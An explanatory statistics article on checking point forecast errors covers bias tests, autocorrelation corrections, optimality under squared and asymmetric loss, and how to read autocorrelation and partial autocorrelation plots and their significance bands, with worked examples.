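# Checking a point forecaster's errors: autocorrelation tests, normality tests and what they say about prediction intervals

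## What is a forecast error, and what should a good error series look like?

A point forecast is a single number for a future value, such as 102 loaves next week or 2.1% inflation next year, with no statement of uncertainty. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, and repeated forecasts produce a series of errors. Statisticians have standard checks for whether the errors average zero, whether earlier errors help to predict later ones, and whether the errors follow a normal distribution, the symmetric bell-shaped curve behind many textbook formulas. If the errors pass, forecasters often take this as grounds for putting a range around the next forecast and attaching a probability to it.

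That range matters because decisions depend on it. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) describes a sales manager who asks for one target figure for demand. The manager could make too much and pay to store it, or make too little and lose sales, and a single number doesn't help weigh those risks. Whether clean errors justify giving a range depends a good deal on what "clean" means.

### Errors and horizons

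The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, where the forecaster issued the forecast before knowing the outcome. A positive error means the forecast was too low. Some writers subtract the outcome from the forecast instead, which only reverses the sign of each error. The horizon, h, is the number of steps between the time of the forecast and the time it is for.

Suppose a bakery forecasts weekly sales by exponential smoothing, where each new forecast is a weighted average of the latest outcome and the previous forecast. The bakery gives each a weight of one half, and its first forecast is 100 loaves.

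| Week | Forecast from the week before | Sales | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 104 | +4 |
| 2 | 102 | 98 | −4 |
| 3 | 100 | 106 | +6 |
| 4 | 103 | 101 | −2 |
| 5 | 102 | 108 | +6 |
| 6 | 105 | 103 | −2 |

The six errors average +1.3, and their signs alternate. The positive average might mean that the method forecasts too low, and the alternating signs might mean that it adjusts too much to each week's sales, but six errors are far too few to tell.

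All of these are one-step errors, with h = 1. Exponential smoothing gives the same number for every horizon, so at the end of week 4 the bakery's forecast for week 6 was also 102. That two-step forecast had an error of +1, while the one-step forecast for the same week had an error of −2. An error therefore belongs to a starting time and a horizon together, and Chatfield insists on stating both. If f(t, h) is the forecast that the bakery makes at time t for h steps ahead, and y(t + h) is the eventual outcome, the error is

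e(t, h) = y(t + h) − f(t, h).

For one-step forecasts, we can shorten the notation for the error in period t to e_t. Errors usually grow with the horizon because the unpredictable changes at each step accumulate, although the two-step forecast happened to do better here.

### Three things that go by the name of error

A forecasting method is a rule for computing forecasts. A model is a mathematical description of how the data arise, and a method need not have one behind it. Chatfield draws this line because one kind of "error" exists only inside a model. In a first-order autoregression, for example, each value is a fixed multiple of the previous value plus a random disturbance:

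y_t = α·y_(t−1) + ε_t.

The disturbance ε_t is the theoretical error term. Engineers call it noise, and it is not a mistake in the everyday sense. We cannot observe it directly because we do not know α exactly. Modellers usually assume that the disturbances are independent and normal, with mean zero and constant variance.

A forecaster can observe only the gap between an outcome and a number computed from an estimate of α. If the outcome was among the data used for the estimate, the gap is a residual. If the outcome arrived afterwards, the gap is an out-of-sample error, and only this is a forecast error in the strict sense. Suppose the true α is 0.5, the forecaster's estimate is 0.6, the current value is 10 and the next value is 7. The theoretical error term is 7 − 5 = 2. The forecaster predicted 6, so the observed gap is 7 − 6 = 1, whether it is a residual or an out-of-sample error. The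 bakery's errors are out-of-sample because it fixed its weight of one half in advance. If it had tried every possible weight on the six weeks and kept the best one, the errors under that weight would be residuals.

Residuals can look good even when a model forecasts poorly. *Evaluating the regression model*, a page of the online OTexts textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, points out that the residuals of an ordinary regression with an intercept always sum to zero, because the fitting procedure forces them to. Their zero average therefore doesn't show that the forecasts will be unbiased on new data.

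Chatfield observes that out-of-sample errors typically have a larger variance than residuals in practice, although one might expect both to behave like the theoretical error terms if the model were correct and the world did not change. Much textbook advice on checking errors is nonetheless about residuals, which every fitted model produces. A person who forecasts by judgment has a track record but no fitted model, and so no residuals.

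### Two essential properties and two useful ones

In the *Residual diagnostics* section of their textbook, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos treat zero mean and no autocorrelation as essential properties of residuals, and constant variance and a normal distribution as useful but not necessary.

The errors should have a mean of zero. If the expected error is not zero, the forecasts are biased, which is easy to correct by adding the average residual to every forecast.

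Autocorrelation is the correlation between errors a fixed number of steps apart. That number is the lag, k, and r_k is the autocorrelation at that lag computed from the sample. If errors one week apart had a correlation of 0.5, then after an error of +6 the forecaster should expect an error of about +3 next week, and so should raise next week's forecast by 3. Diebold argues in a forecasting textbook that one-step errors that are correlated over time can be forecast, and that if the errors can be forecast, the original forecast cannot be very good. But according to OTexts, a regression with autocorrelated errors still gives unbiased forecasts. They are inefficient because they leave information unused, and their prediction intervals are usually wider than they need to be. Autocorrelation is harder to fix than bias because the forecaster has to model the leftover pattern.

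Constant variance and normality matter for the range around the forecast. The standard formula for a 95% range is

forecast ± 1.96 × σ_h,

where σ_h is the standard deviation of the errors at horizon h. Using one σ_h for every period presumes that the variance stays put. The multiplier 1.96 comes from the normal curve, and Chatfield names two main ways for it to mislead: the errors may be lopsided, or they may have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors turn up more often than the normal curve allows. OTexts shows both of the useful properties failing mildly in a regression for US quarterly consumption. The residuals vary more in some years than in others and lean slightly to one side, and either fault may make the intervals inaccurate. The point forecasts can survive both.

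The "essential" properties are therefore necessary for a good point forecast but not sufficient for a prediction interval. They also can't be used to tell which of two methods is better, and the textbook warns against choosing a method by them. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two independent random parts, and one forecaster can see one of the parts in advance while another can see neither. Both can have errors with all four properties, even though the second forecaster's errors are much larger.

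### From white noise to independence

Diebold defines white noise as a series with zero mean, constant variance and no correlation over time. This definition adds constant variance to the two essential properties. Forecasters usually check for white noise with plots and tests of autocorrelation. Correlation picks up only straight-line relationships, so the values in a white noise series can still depend on one another in other ways.

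A forecast error series can be white noise and still be partly predictable. For example, suppose each toss of a fair coin scores +1 or −1, and each error is the current score plus the product of the previous two scores. These errors have mean zero, a constant variance of 2 and zero autocorrelation at every lag, so they are white noise. But an observer who has worked out the earlier scores from the earlier errors knows the product before the next toss, and correcting the forecast by that product halves the error variance from 2 to 1.

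A stronger condition rules this out by requiring the conditional mean of the next error, its expected value given everything in the past, to be zero whatever the past was. A series that meets this condition is called a martingale difference sequence. No rule based on past errors, linear or otherwise, can improve its point forecast, judged by squared error. The size of the next error may still be predictable. Suppose a fair coin determines each error's sign, and its size is either 1 or 3, staying the same as last time with probability 0.9 and switching otherwise. The best guess for the next error is always zero, but its conditional variance, the variance given what is known now, is 8.2 after an error of size 3 and 1.8 after an error of size 1.

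A still stronger requirement is that the errors be independent and identically distributed, meaning that every error comes from the same distribution and past errors carry no information about the next one, whether about its mean, its variance or anything else. Diebold calls this independent or strong white noise, and Gaussian white noise if the distribution is also normal. Zero correlation implies independence if the errors are jointly normal as a whole series, but a bell-shaped histogram of the individual errors does not establish joint normality.

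Textbooks differ on which of these conditions "white noise" refers to. *White Noise and Linear Time Series*, a section of Ruey Tsay's textbook on financial data, defines white noise as independent and identically distributed, then adds that in practice a series is white noise if all its sample autocorrelations are close to zero. But a series can meet that practical test without being independent and identically distributed, as both coin games show. Cryer and Chan's chapter *Model Diagnostics* moves from white noise to independent normal errors in consecutive sentences.

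"Memoryless" is an even looser term. Some forecasters use it for errors with no autocorrelation, others for errors that are fully independent. The errors of size 1 and 3 are memoryless only in the first sense. Confusing the two senses does no harm to a point forecast in this case, because the best correction is zero either way, but it can make a prediction interval much too wide or too narrow, because the right width depends on the size of the last error.

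### What a test result means

Most of the formal checks are hypothesis tests. A test starts from a null hypothesis, a definite claim such as "the expected error is zero". The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The tester rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a threshold, usually 5%. The size of a test is its probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis. It should match the threshold, but may not if the test's assumptions fail. Power is the probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis, and it depends on how far the hypothesis is from the truth and on the number of errors. If the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1 and a true bias of 0.2, a 5% test of zero mean detects the bias about half the time with 100 errors but only about one time in six with 25, so passing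 the test with 25 errors is very weak evidence against a bias of that size.

A small p-value can mislead in the opposite direction. For the consumption regression, OTexts reports a joint test of the first ten autocorrelations with a p-value of 0.042, which is significant at the 5% level. The one autocorrelation that stands out in the plot, at a lag of seven quarters, is not particularly large, and OTexts describes it as unlikely to noticeably affect the forecasts or their intervals.

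### A range for the mean and a range for the next outcome

A confidence interval is a range for a fixed unknown quantity, such as the expected error. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future outcome with a stated probability. Some authors use "confidence interval" for both. Chatfield objects that the two involve different kinds of probability statement, because a future value is still random at the time of the forecast.

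Confidence intervals and prediction intervals also differ in width. Suppose a forecaster has 100 independent normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The standard error of their mean is 1/√100 = 0.1, so the 95% confidence interval for the expected error is about ±0.2. The 95% prediction interval for the next error is about ±2, ten times as wide. With 10,000 errors, the confidence interval would shrink to ±0.02, but the prediction interval would stay at about ±2 because estimating the average more precisely doesn't make individual errors vary less.

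If a forecaster confused the two and gave ±0.2 as the 95% range for the next outcome, only about 16% of outcomes would fall inside the range. This share is called the coverage of the prediction intervals.

Even when a prediction interval is correct, its stated probability applies to only one outcome. A firm may forecast sales for each month of the coming year and give each month its own 95% interval. Chatfield warns that the chance of at least one month's sales falling outside its interval is much greater than 5%. If the misses are independent across months, that chance is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

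## Are the errors zero on average, and should they be uncorrelated?

The usual check for bias is a t-test. It compares the average error with the amount by which an average of n errors would vary by chance. If ē is the average error and s is the standard deviation of the errors, then

t = ē / (s/√n).

The denominator is the standard error of the mean. Suppose a forecaster has 100 errors with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, so the standard error is 0.1 and t is 2.5. If the expected error were zero, a t-value at least this far from zero would occur about 1.4% of the time, so the forecaster would conclude at the 5% level that the forecasts are too low.

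Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, set out when a t-test of whether the mean error is zero is valid. The test is exact if the errors are independent and normal with constant variance. If they are independent and identically distributed but not normal, it is approximately right in large samples. Autocorrelation is a more serious problem than non-normality because it makes s/√n the wrong standard error even in large samples.

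### Correcting the test for autocorrelation

The variance of an average depends on how the errors move together as well as on how much each one varies. For a long series it is approximately

(σ²/n) × (1 + 2ρ_1 + 2ρ_2 + 2ρ_3 + …),

where σ² is the variance of a single error and ρ_k is the true autocorrelation at lag k. If the autocorrelations are all zero, the bracket equals 1 and the usual formula holds. But suppose the 100 errors follow a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.5. Their autocorrelations are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to 1, so the bracket equals 3. The standard error grows by a factor of √3, from 0.1 to about 0.17, and t falls from 2.5 to about 1.4. A value that size would turn up about 15% of the time without any bias. The 100 errors carry only as much information about the mean as 33 independent ones would.

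Ignoring positive autocorrelation produces many false alarms. With a coefficient of 0.5, the ordinary 5% test rejects a true hypothesis of zero bias about 26% of the time, and with a coefficient of 0.7 about 41% of the time. Negative autocorrelation makes the test miss biases that the data could reveal. With a coefficient of −0.5, the variance of the mean error is only about one third of what the test assumes.

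Statisticians call σ² times the bracket the long-run variance. The corrected test uses an estimate of it in place of s², as the time-series software JDemetra+ does in its bias test. The sum in the bracket has infinitely many terms, but the forecaster has only n errors. The most common solution, the Newey-West estimator, keeps the autocorrelations up to some lag S and gives them steadily declining weights. A textbook rule sets S to 0.75 times the cube root of n, which is 4 for 100 errors after rounding up. The usual weights are then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. In the example, this correction is too small. Even a forecaster who knew the true autocorrelations would get a bracket of about 2.2 instead of 3, and a t of about 1.7.

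Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *HAR Inference*, measured the consequences by simulation. In tests on the mean of 200 observations from an autoregression with coefficient 0.7, the textbook correction rejected a true hypothesis nearly 14% of the time instead of 5%. They recommend a much larger S, 1.3 times the square root of n, and larger critical values that allow for the uncertainty in the estimated long-run variance. In a related simulation of tests on a regression coefficient, with the same degree of dependence, these changes cut false rejections from 18% to about 11%, still twice the intended rate.

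The problem is worse in the short records that forecasters often have. JDemetra+ therefore offers larger critical values of this kind, following Coroneo and Iacone's work on comparing forecasts in small samples.

The sign test is another option for a short record. It counts how many errors are positive. If each error is as likely to be positive as negative, the count behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. Diebold and Lopez point out that the test needs neither normality nor constant variance. But it needs independent errors, and it checks whether the median error is zero, not the mean.

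Tests for bias can mislead when they wrongly assume that errors are independent. Coleman (1999), in *Nonparametric Tests for Bias in Estimates and Forecasts*, applied the sign test to projections of US state populations. One method's 20-year projections were too high in only 34.7% of 144 cases. If the errors were independent, this would be very strong evidence of bias. But the cases came from 48 states and three starting years, and an unexpected national change in births would push many states' errors in the same direction. Coleman warns that the errors may not be independent. Coleman also treats five consecutive errors with the same sign as significant at the 5% level, because the chance is 1 in 32. That is correct only if the tester names the sign in advance; otherwise, the chance is 1 in 16.

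### Biases that cancel

An average error of zero can hide two opposite biases. Suppose a forecaster's predictions are half a point too high in slumps and half a point too low in booms, and slumps and booms are equally common. The errors average zero, but anyone who knows the current state of the economy can improve every forecast.

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, proposed a test that can detect some of these patterns. It fits a straight line to past outcomes and forecasts:

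outcome = α + β × forecast + residual.

If the forecasts need no correction, α is 0 and β is 1, and the forecaster tests both values jointly. A slope below 1 means that high forecasts tend to be too high and low forecasts too low. A slope above 1 means that the forecasts don't vary enough. The regression also splits the mean squared error into three parts:

(mean error)² + (1 − β)² × variance of the forecasts + variance of the residuals.

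A t-test of the mean error checks only for average bias. Mincer and Zarnowitz studied several sets of American business forecasts, including one of eleven annual forecasts of gross national product for 1953–63. These forecasts averaged $459.9 billion and the outcomes $458.1 billion, so there was almost no average bias, and the mean error accounted for under 5% of the squared error. But the slope from regressing outcomes on forecasts was 0.925, and its departure from 1 accounted for about 55%. On the fitted line, a forecast of $350 billion corresponds to an outcome of $356 billion, and a forecast of $550 billion to one of $541 billion. Eleven years is a short record, and because output mostly grew over the period, the low forecasts were also the early ones, so the slope could reflect a bias that drifted over time. In most of the other sets, the main fault was average bias, especially forecasts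 of output and consumption that were too low.

A test for bias should regress the errors on something known when the forecast was made, such as the forecast itself. Regressing them on the outcome would find a "bias" even in the best possible forecasts. These look too low when outcomes turn out high, because high outcomes are disproportionately those that had a positive surprise.

Earlier studies had generally found the Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts unbiased. Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, sorted the errors by whether inflation was below the bank's target at the time of the forecast. They found that forecasts one quarter and three quarters ahead tended to be too high when inflation was below the target and too low when it was above. Both biases were toward the target, but they can offset each other in an average over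 all periods. The bank's forecasts of growth and unemployment showed no comparable pattern. The paper also cites a similar finding for the European Central Bank.

The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression is still in regular use. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) applies it, with Newey-West standard errors, to forecasts of how much asset prices will fluctuate. But passing it shows only that the forecast itself doesn't help predict the error. Diebold and Lopez call this partial optimality, meaning that some chosen set of information cannot predict the errors. Full optimality would require that nothing known at the time could predict them. A tester can check more of that information by adding variables to the regression, but can't check all of it.

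### What an optimal forecaster's errors look like

Under squared loss, the cost of an error is proportional to its square. If Y is the outcome and f is the forecast, the expected cost given what is known now is

E[(Y − f)²] = variance of Y + (E[Y] − f)².

The forecaster can't change the variance of Y, so the best forecast is the expected value of Y given everything the forecaster knows now. The error of that forecast has an expected value of zero whatever the forecaster knows, so it can't be correlated with any of that information.

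For one-step forecasts, that information includes the previous error. When the bakery forecasts week 6, it already knows its error for week 5. An optimal forecaster's one-step errors must therefore be uncorrelated at every lag.

Multi-step forecasts are different because the forecaster makes the next one before learning how the last one turned out. Suppose a quantity follows a daily autoregression with coefficient 0.5, and call each day's random disturbance ε. On Monday the forecaster predicts Wednesday's value, and on Tuesday predicts Thursday's. Half of each disturbance carries over to the next day, so the errors are

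- for Wednesday: ε_Wed + 0.5 ε_Tue
- for Thursday: ε_Thu + 0.5 ε_Wed.

Wednesday's disturbance appears in both errors, and the forecaster could not have known it on Monday or Tuesday. If each disturbance has variance σ², the covariance of the two errors is 0.5σ² and the variance of each is 1.25σ². Their correlation is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. Friday's error is ε_Fri + 0.5 ε_Thu, which shares no disturbance with Wednesday's error, so the autocorrelation at lag 2 is zero.

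The forecaster can't use the correlation of 0.4 to improve the two-step forecasts, because Wednesday's error isn't known yet on Tuesday, when the forecast for Thursday is due. Correlated multi-step errors therefore don't prove that a forecast is poor. Patton and Timmermann (2005), in *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality*, state the general rule that, under squared loss, optimal h-step errors have no autocorrelation beyond lag h − 1. Forecasters also describe these errors as behaving like a moving average of order h − 1, which is a weighted sum of the latest h disturbances. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) points out that errors for different horizons from the same starting day also overlap. In the example, Monday's one-step and two-step errors share Tuesday's disturbance and have a correlation of about 0.45.

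A perfect forecaster's multi-step errors therefore still need the corrected t-test. With an autocorrelation of 0.4 at lag 1 and none beyond, the bracket is 1.8, and the t of 2.5 from the earlier example would fall to about 1.9. The Newey-West estimator with h − 1 lags, which *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* uses to compare the accuracy of multi-step forecasts, would correct too little here. With h = 2, its declining weights count the lag-1 autocorrelation at half its value, so the bracket comes out at 1.4 instead of 1.8. Diebold and Lopez describe a method that avoids the estimate. For two-step forecasts, the tester puts alternate errors into two series, tests each at the 2.5% level, and rejects if either test does. Each series has only half the data, so the method loses power.

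A forecaster can correct for autocorrelation at lag h or beyond, because the earlier error is known by the time of the new forecast. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) does this for averages of several forecasts by multiplying the latest known h-step error by the estimated autocorrelation at lag h and adding the result to the new forecast. If two-step errors had an autocorrelation of 0.3 at lag 2 and the latest known error was +2, the forecaster would raise the next forecast by 0.6. Seong and Lee found that a similar correction, based on an autoregression of past errors, consistently reduced the Bank of Korea's root mean squared error.

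### Forecasts that are not meant to be the mean

All of this depends on squared loss. A forecaster who wants to minimise the average absolute error should report the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall below. Suppose a delivery is equally likely to be 0, 2 or 10 days late, so the mean delay is 4 days and the median is 2. Forecasting 2 gives an average absolute error of 3.3 days, against 4 days for a forecast of 4. But the errors from forecasting 2 are −2, 0 and +8, which average +2, so the forecast would fail a test of zero mean even though it minimises the average absolute error. It would pass a sign test, because positive and negative errors are equally common.

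Forecasts of company earnings may be a real case. *Are analysts' loss functions asymmetric?* describes research that attributes analysts' apparent optimism to minimising absolute error when earnings have a skewed distribution. The competing explanation is that analysts' incentives penalise errors in one direction more than the other.

Such asymmetric loss is common in business. If the bakery loses 3 in profit for each loaf it is short and 1 for each unsold loaf, it should choose the number that demand will stay below 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of the time. If demand is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, that number is about 107, and the errors average about −7. If the standard deviation rises to 20, the best number is about 113 and the average error doubles. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* makes the general point that the best amount of bias changes with the uncertainty.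 If uncertain weeks come in runs, so do larger biases, and even one-step errors become autocorrelated. Timmermann and Patton, in *Properties of Optimal Forecasts*, show that all the standard properties of optimal errors can fail under asymmetric loss and nonlinear processes.

Some tests of optimality work even when the loss function is unknown. Patton and Timmermann prove that if only the mean of the outcome changes over time, and the loss depends only on the error, the optimal bias is constant. The one-step errors of an optimal forecast may then have a non-zero mean but must still be uncorrelated. They applied this to the median forecast in a quarterly survey of US professional forecasters. From 1983 to 2003 the inflation errors averaged −0.35, with a t-statistic of −4.73, so the forecasts were clearly too high on average, but the errors showed no significant autocorrelation up to lag 12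 and no sign of changing variance. They reject optimality under squared loss but find no evidence against it under some other loss function.

That is a weak defence of the forecasters, because almost any constant bias would pass the same test, including one caused by a mistake. The tester can't tell from the errors alone whether a bias is deliberate, and so needs to know what the forecaster was trying to report, or how much errors in each direction harm the people using the forecast. If the forecast is meant to be a mean, the zero-mean test applies in full.

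### An oracle that sees only the last reading

Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *TEFL*, a paper on neural-network forecasting, that even an "oracle" forecaster makes correlated errors when observations are noisy. This seems to contradict the rule that optimal one-step errors are uncorrelated. In their model, a hidden state evolves over time, and the forecaster sees only the state plus measurement noise. The oracle knows exactly how the state evolves and how large the noise is. Under the paper's conditions, the oracle's successive one-step errors have nonzero covariance, so adding a multiple of the last error to the next forecast improves it.

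The oracle's errors are correlated because its forecast, E[y_t | y_(t−1)], is the expected value of the next observation given only the latest one. The last error is y_(t−1) minus the forecast made from y_(t−2), so it contains an older observation that the oracle does not use. A forecaster who used the whole history of observations would have uncorrelated errors, as the derivation requires. In Diebold and Lopez's terms, the oracle is only partially optimal.

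For example, suppose the hidden state follows an autoregression with coefficient 0.9, and the state and the measurement noise each have variance 1. The best forecast from the latest reading alone is 0.45 times that reading. Its errors have a variance of about 1.60 and a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.11. The autocorrelation is negative because a reading well above what the earlier one implied is probably high partly because of noise. The oracle can't compare the two readings, so its next forecast tends to be too high. Adding the best multiple of the last error to the forecast reduces the variance only to 1.57, while using the full history would reduce it to 1.44.

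The argument still matters in practice because most neural forecasters read a fixed window of recent data. Huang and colleagues fed past errors back into five such models on ten datasets. Averaged over the models, the mean absolute error fell on every dataset, by 2% to 14%. They acknowledge that adding the feedback to a 96-step window is roughly equivalent to using a 192-step window, though the feedback still helped when they lengthened the window. But the gains are not a clean test of the theory, because the training method first encourages the base model to leave patterned errors for the correction to use.

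## How do autocorrelation and partial autocorrelation plots show memory in the errors?

To see whether errors have a memory, forecasters usually plot the autocorrelations of the errors, with one spike for each lag. Most software also draws a significance band, a pair of horizontal lines within which a spike would usually fall if the true autocorrelation were zero. A plot of the partial autocorrelations helps to identify the kind of memory and so the right correction.

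### Computing the autocorrelations

The sample autocorrelation at lag k is

r_k = Σ (e_t − ē)(e_(t−k) − ē) / Σ (e_t − ē)²,

where ē is the average error. The top sum runs from t = k + 1 to n, and the bottom sum runs over all n errors. A product in the top sum is positive when two errors k steps apart lie on the same side of the average, and negative when they lie on opposite sides.

The bakery's six errors were +4, −4, +6, −2, +6 and −2, with an average of 1.33. Each error lies on the opposite side of the average from the one before it, so all five products of deviations from the average at lag 1 are negative. These products add up to −85.8 and the squared deviations add up to 101.3, which gives r_1 = −0.85. At lag 5, only one pair of errors is left. Hassani, Mashhad and colleagues (2025), in *White Noise and Its Misapplications*, repeat the statisticians Box and Jenkins's advice to use at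 least 50 observations and no lags beyond n/4.

### Where the band comes from

Suppose the errors are independent and identically distributed, with mean zero and variance σ². Each product e_t × e_(t−k) then has mean zero and variance σ² × σ² = σ⁴. Products for different periods are uncorrelated, even if they share an error. For example, the expected value of (e_3 e_2) × (e_2 e_1) is zero because e_3 has mean zero whatever the other two are. The top sum therefore has a variance of (n − k)σ⁴, which is about nσ⁴ when k is small compared with n. The bottom sum is close to nσ². Dividing one by the other gives

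variance of r_k ≈ nσ⁴ / (nσ²)² = 1/n.

The standard deviation of r_k is thus about 1/√n. In large samples, r_k is approximately normal, so it falls within ±1.96/√n about 95% of the time. For 100 errors, the band is ±0.196.

Dalla, Giraitis and Phillips (2020), in *Robust Tests for White Noise and Cross-Correlation*, trace this band to Udny Yule, who introduced it in 1926 under the simplifying assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed. The band is slightly too wide at long lags, where the numerator of the autocorrelation sums fewer products. Dufour (2000), in *ARIMA model validation*, gives a more accurate variance for the autocorrelation at lag k, (n − k)/(n(n + 2)). With 100 errors, this narrows the band to ±0.193 at lag 1 and ±0.174 at lag 20.

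The sample autocorrelations of any series, taken over all lags from 1 to n − 1, add up to exactly −1/2. Hassani and colleagues raise the more basic objection that this is a contradiction at the heart of the theory of white noise, but the sum results only from subtracting the average. The deviations from ē add up to zero, so the square of their sum is also zero. That square equals the sum of the squared deviations plus twice the sum of the cross-products, so the cross-products must add up to minus half the sum of the squares. The effect on any single lag is small. For 100 independent errors, the expected value of r_1 is −0.01 instead of zero, compared with a band of ±0.196.

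Their simulation doesn't support the alarm either. They generated 5,000 series of 1,000 normal white noise values and correlated the sample autocorrelations at different lags with one another. Among the first 25 lags, these correlations ranged from about −0.04 to 0.04, which is roughly what chance alone would produce with 300 pairs of lags and 5,000 series.

The band does depend on the true autocorrelations being zero at every lag, not only at the lag in question. In 1946 Maurice Bartlett derived a formula for the general case. If ρ_k is the true autocorrelation at lag k, then

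n × variance of r_k ≈ Σ (ρ_(j+k) + ρ_(j−k) − 2ρ_j ρ_k)²,

where j runs from 1 to infinity and ρ_0 = 1. If all the other autocorrelations are zero, only the term with j = k survives. It equals 1, which gives back the usual band.

Bartlett's formula matters for multi-step forecasts because even an optimal forecaster's h-step errors can be correlated up to lag h − 1. From lag h onwards, the formula's right-hand side becomes 1 + 2(ρ_1² + … + ρ_(h−1)²). For the optimal two-step errors in the earlier example, which have an autocorrelation of 0.4 at lag 1 and zero at longer lags, the band for 100 errors should be ±0.225 from lag 2 onwards.

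### Partial autocorrelation

Suppose each error is half the previous error plus a new disturbance. Errors two steps apart then have an autocorrelation of 0.25, but only because both are correlated with the error between them. If a forecaster already knows the latest error, also knowing the one before it doesn't improve the forecast.

The partial autocorrelation at lag k is the correlation between errors k steps apart after removing the linear effect of the errors between them. At lag 2, we predict e_t from e_(t−1) with a straight line, predict e_(t−2) from e_(t−1) in the same way, and correlate what is left over. If the errors have mean zero and variance 1, the leftovers are e_t − r_1 e_(t−1) and e_(t−2) − r_1 e_(t−1). Their covariance is r_2 − r_1², and each has a variance of 1 − r_1². The partial autocorrelation at lag 2, which statisticians write as φ_22, is therefore

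φ_22 = (r_2 − r_1²) / (1 − r_1²).

No errors lie between an error and the one just before it, so the partial autocorrelation at lag 1 is r_1. At a longer lag k, the easiest way to get it is to regress each error on the k errors before it and take the coefficient of the oldest one.

If the errors follow an autoregression of order p, meaning each error depends directly on the last p errors, the true partial autocorrelations are zero beyond lag p. For n errors, the sample values beyond lag p vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so software draws the same band of ±1.96/√n on the autocorrelation and partial autocorrelation plots.

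### Reading the two plots together

A forecaster's 100 one-step errors might have autocorrelations of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.05 at lags 1, 2 and 3. The 95% band is ±0.196, so only the lag-1 autocorrelation lies outside it. The partial autocorrelation at lag 2 is (0.12 − 0.30²)/(1 − 0.30²), or about 0.03.

IBM's *Guide to ACF/PACF Plots* gives the usual rules for reading these plots. An autoregression produces autocorrelations that decline exponentially and partial autocorrelations that drop to about zero after a few lags. The number of spikes before the drop is the order of the autoregression. For a moving average, the two patterns are swapped. The table compares the forecaster's errors with the theoretical values for a first-order autoregression and a first-order moving average, both with an autocorrelation of 0.30 at lag 1.

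| | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation, sample | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Autoregression | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Moving average | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial autocorrelation, sample | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Autoregression | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving average | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.03 |

The autoregression fits better than the moving average at lags 2 and 3 on both plots, but the evidence against the moving average is weak. At lag 2, the sample values differ from the moving average's theoretical values by 0.12 and 0.13, each little more than one standard error.

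If the errors follow the autoregression, a forecaster can correct the next forecast by adding 0.30 times the latest error, e_t. If the errors also have a non-zero average, ē, the amount to add is ē + 0.30 × (e_t − ē), which also removes the bias. A forecaster with a fitted model can instead build the autoregression into it and estimate all the coefficients together.

If the true autocorrelation is 0.30, this correction reduces the error variance by 0.30², or 9%, and the standard deviation by less than 5%. Correcting for a clearly visible spike may therefore improve accuracy only slightly. The choice between the two models matters even less here. The moving average correction would add about 0.33 times the latest error and subtract 0.11 times the one before, with ever smaller terms after that. It would reduce the variance by 10% rather than 9%.

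In weekly errors, a lone spike at lag 52 would suggest that the method misses a yearly pattern. If the bakery's r_1 stayed strongly negative over a much longer record, the bakery should lower its smoothing weight from one half.

### Twenty lags and one band

Hassler, Pohle and Zahn (2026), in *Simultaneous Inference Bands for Autocorrelations*, set out three faults of the usual band. One is that it is pointwise: its 95% applies to a single lag, but forecasters look at the whole plot. If the errors are independent, the sample autocorrelations at different lags are nearly independent too. The chance that at least one of 20 spikes falls outside the band is then

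1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A joint band keeps this overall chance at 5%. For 20 lags, each spike must stay inside the band with probability 0.95^(1/20), or about 99.7%, which corresponds to a normal multiplier of 3.02. The joint band is therefore ±3.02/√n, about one and a half times as wide as the usual one.

With 100 errors, the joint band is ±0.302, and the spike of 0.30 in the worked series falls just inside it. If the forecaster had planned to check only three lags, the band would be ±0.239 and the spike would be significant. The forecaster should therefore choose the number of lags before seeing the plot. For one-step errors, there is a good case for checking only a few lags, because the most recent errors and those at any seasonal lag are usually the most informative.

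Hassler and colleagues measured the false alarms and the loss of power by simulating first-order autoregressions of 50, 200 and 800 values, with coefficients from 0 to 0.95. They ran each setting 1,000 times and used 10% tests, so a correct band should give a false alarm in 10% of runs. The table shows how often at least one spike fell outside the band when the disturbances were independent and normal.

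| Series length | Lags | Usual band, no autocorrelation | Joint band, no autocorrelation | Joint band, coefficient 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 43.3% |
| 50 | 10 | 50.9% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| 50 | 25 | 67.8% | 2.1% | 9.0% |
| 200 | 1 | 9.7% | 9.7% | 95.9% |
| 200 | 10 | 60.5% | 8.3% | 82.6% |
| 200 | 25 | 88.7% | 6.6% | 74.1% |

The joint band controls false alarms, but in short records it makes real autocorrelation much harder to detect. With 50 values, checking 25 lags instead of one cuts the chance of detecting a coefficient of 0.25 from 43% to 9%. With 800 values, the joint band detected that coefficient in every run. A clean plot from a short record is therefore weak evidence that the errors have no memory, especially if the plot has many lags.

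An older approach keeps the usual band and counts the spikes outside it. With 20 lags and a 5% band, independent errors produce one such spike on average. Two or more occur about 26% of the time, and three or more about 8% of the time. Counting ignores each spike's size and lag, so a huge spike at lag 1 counts the same as a marginal one at lag 17. Another option is a test that pools the lags into one statistic.

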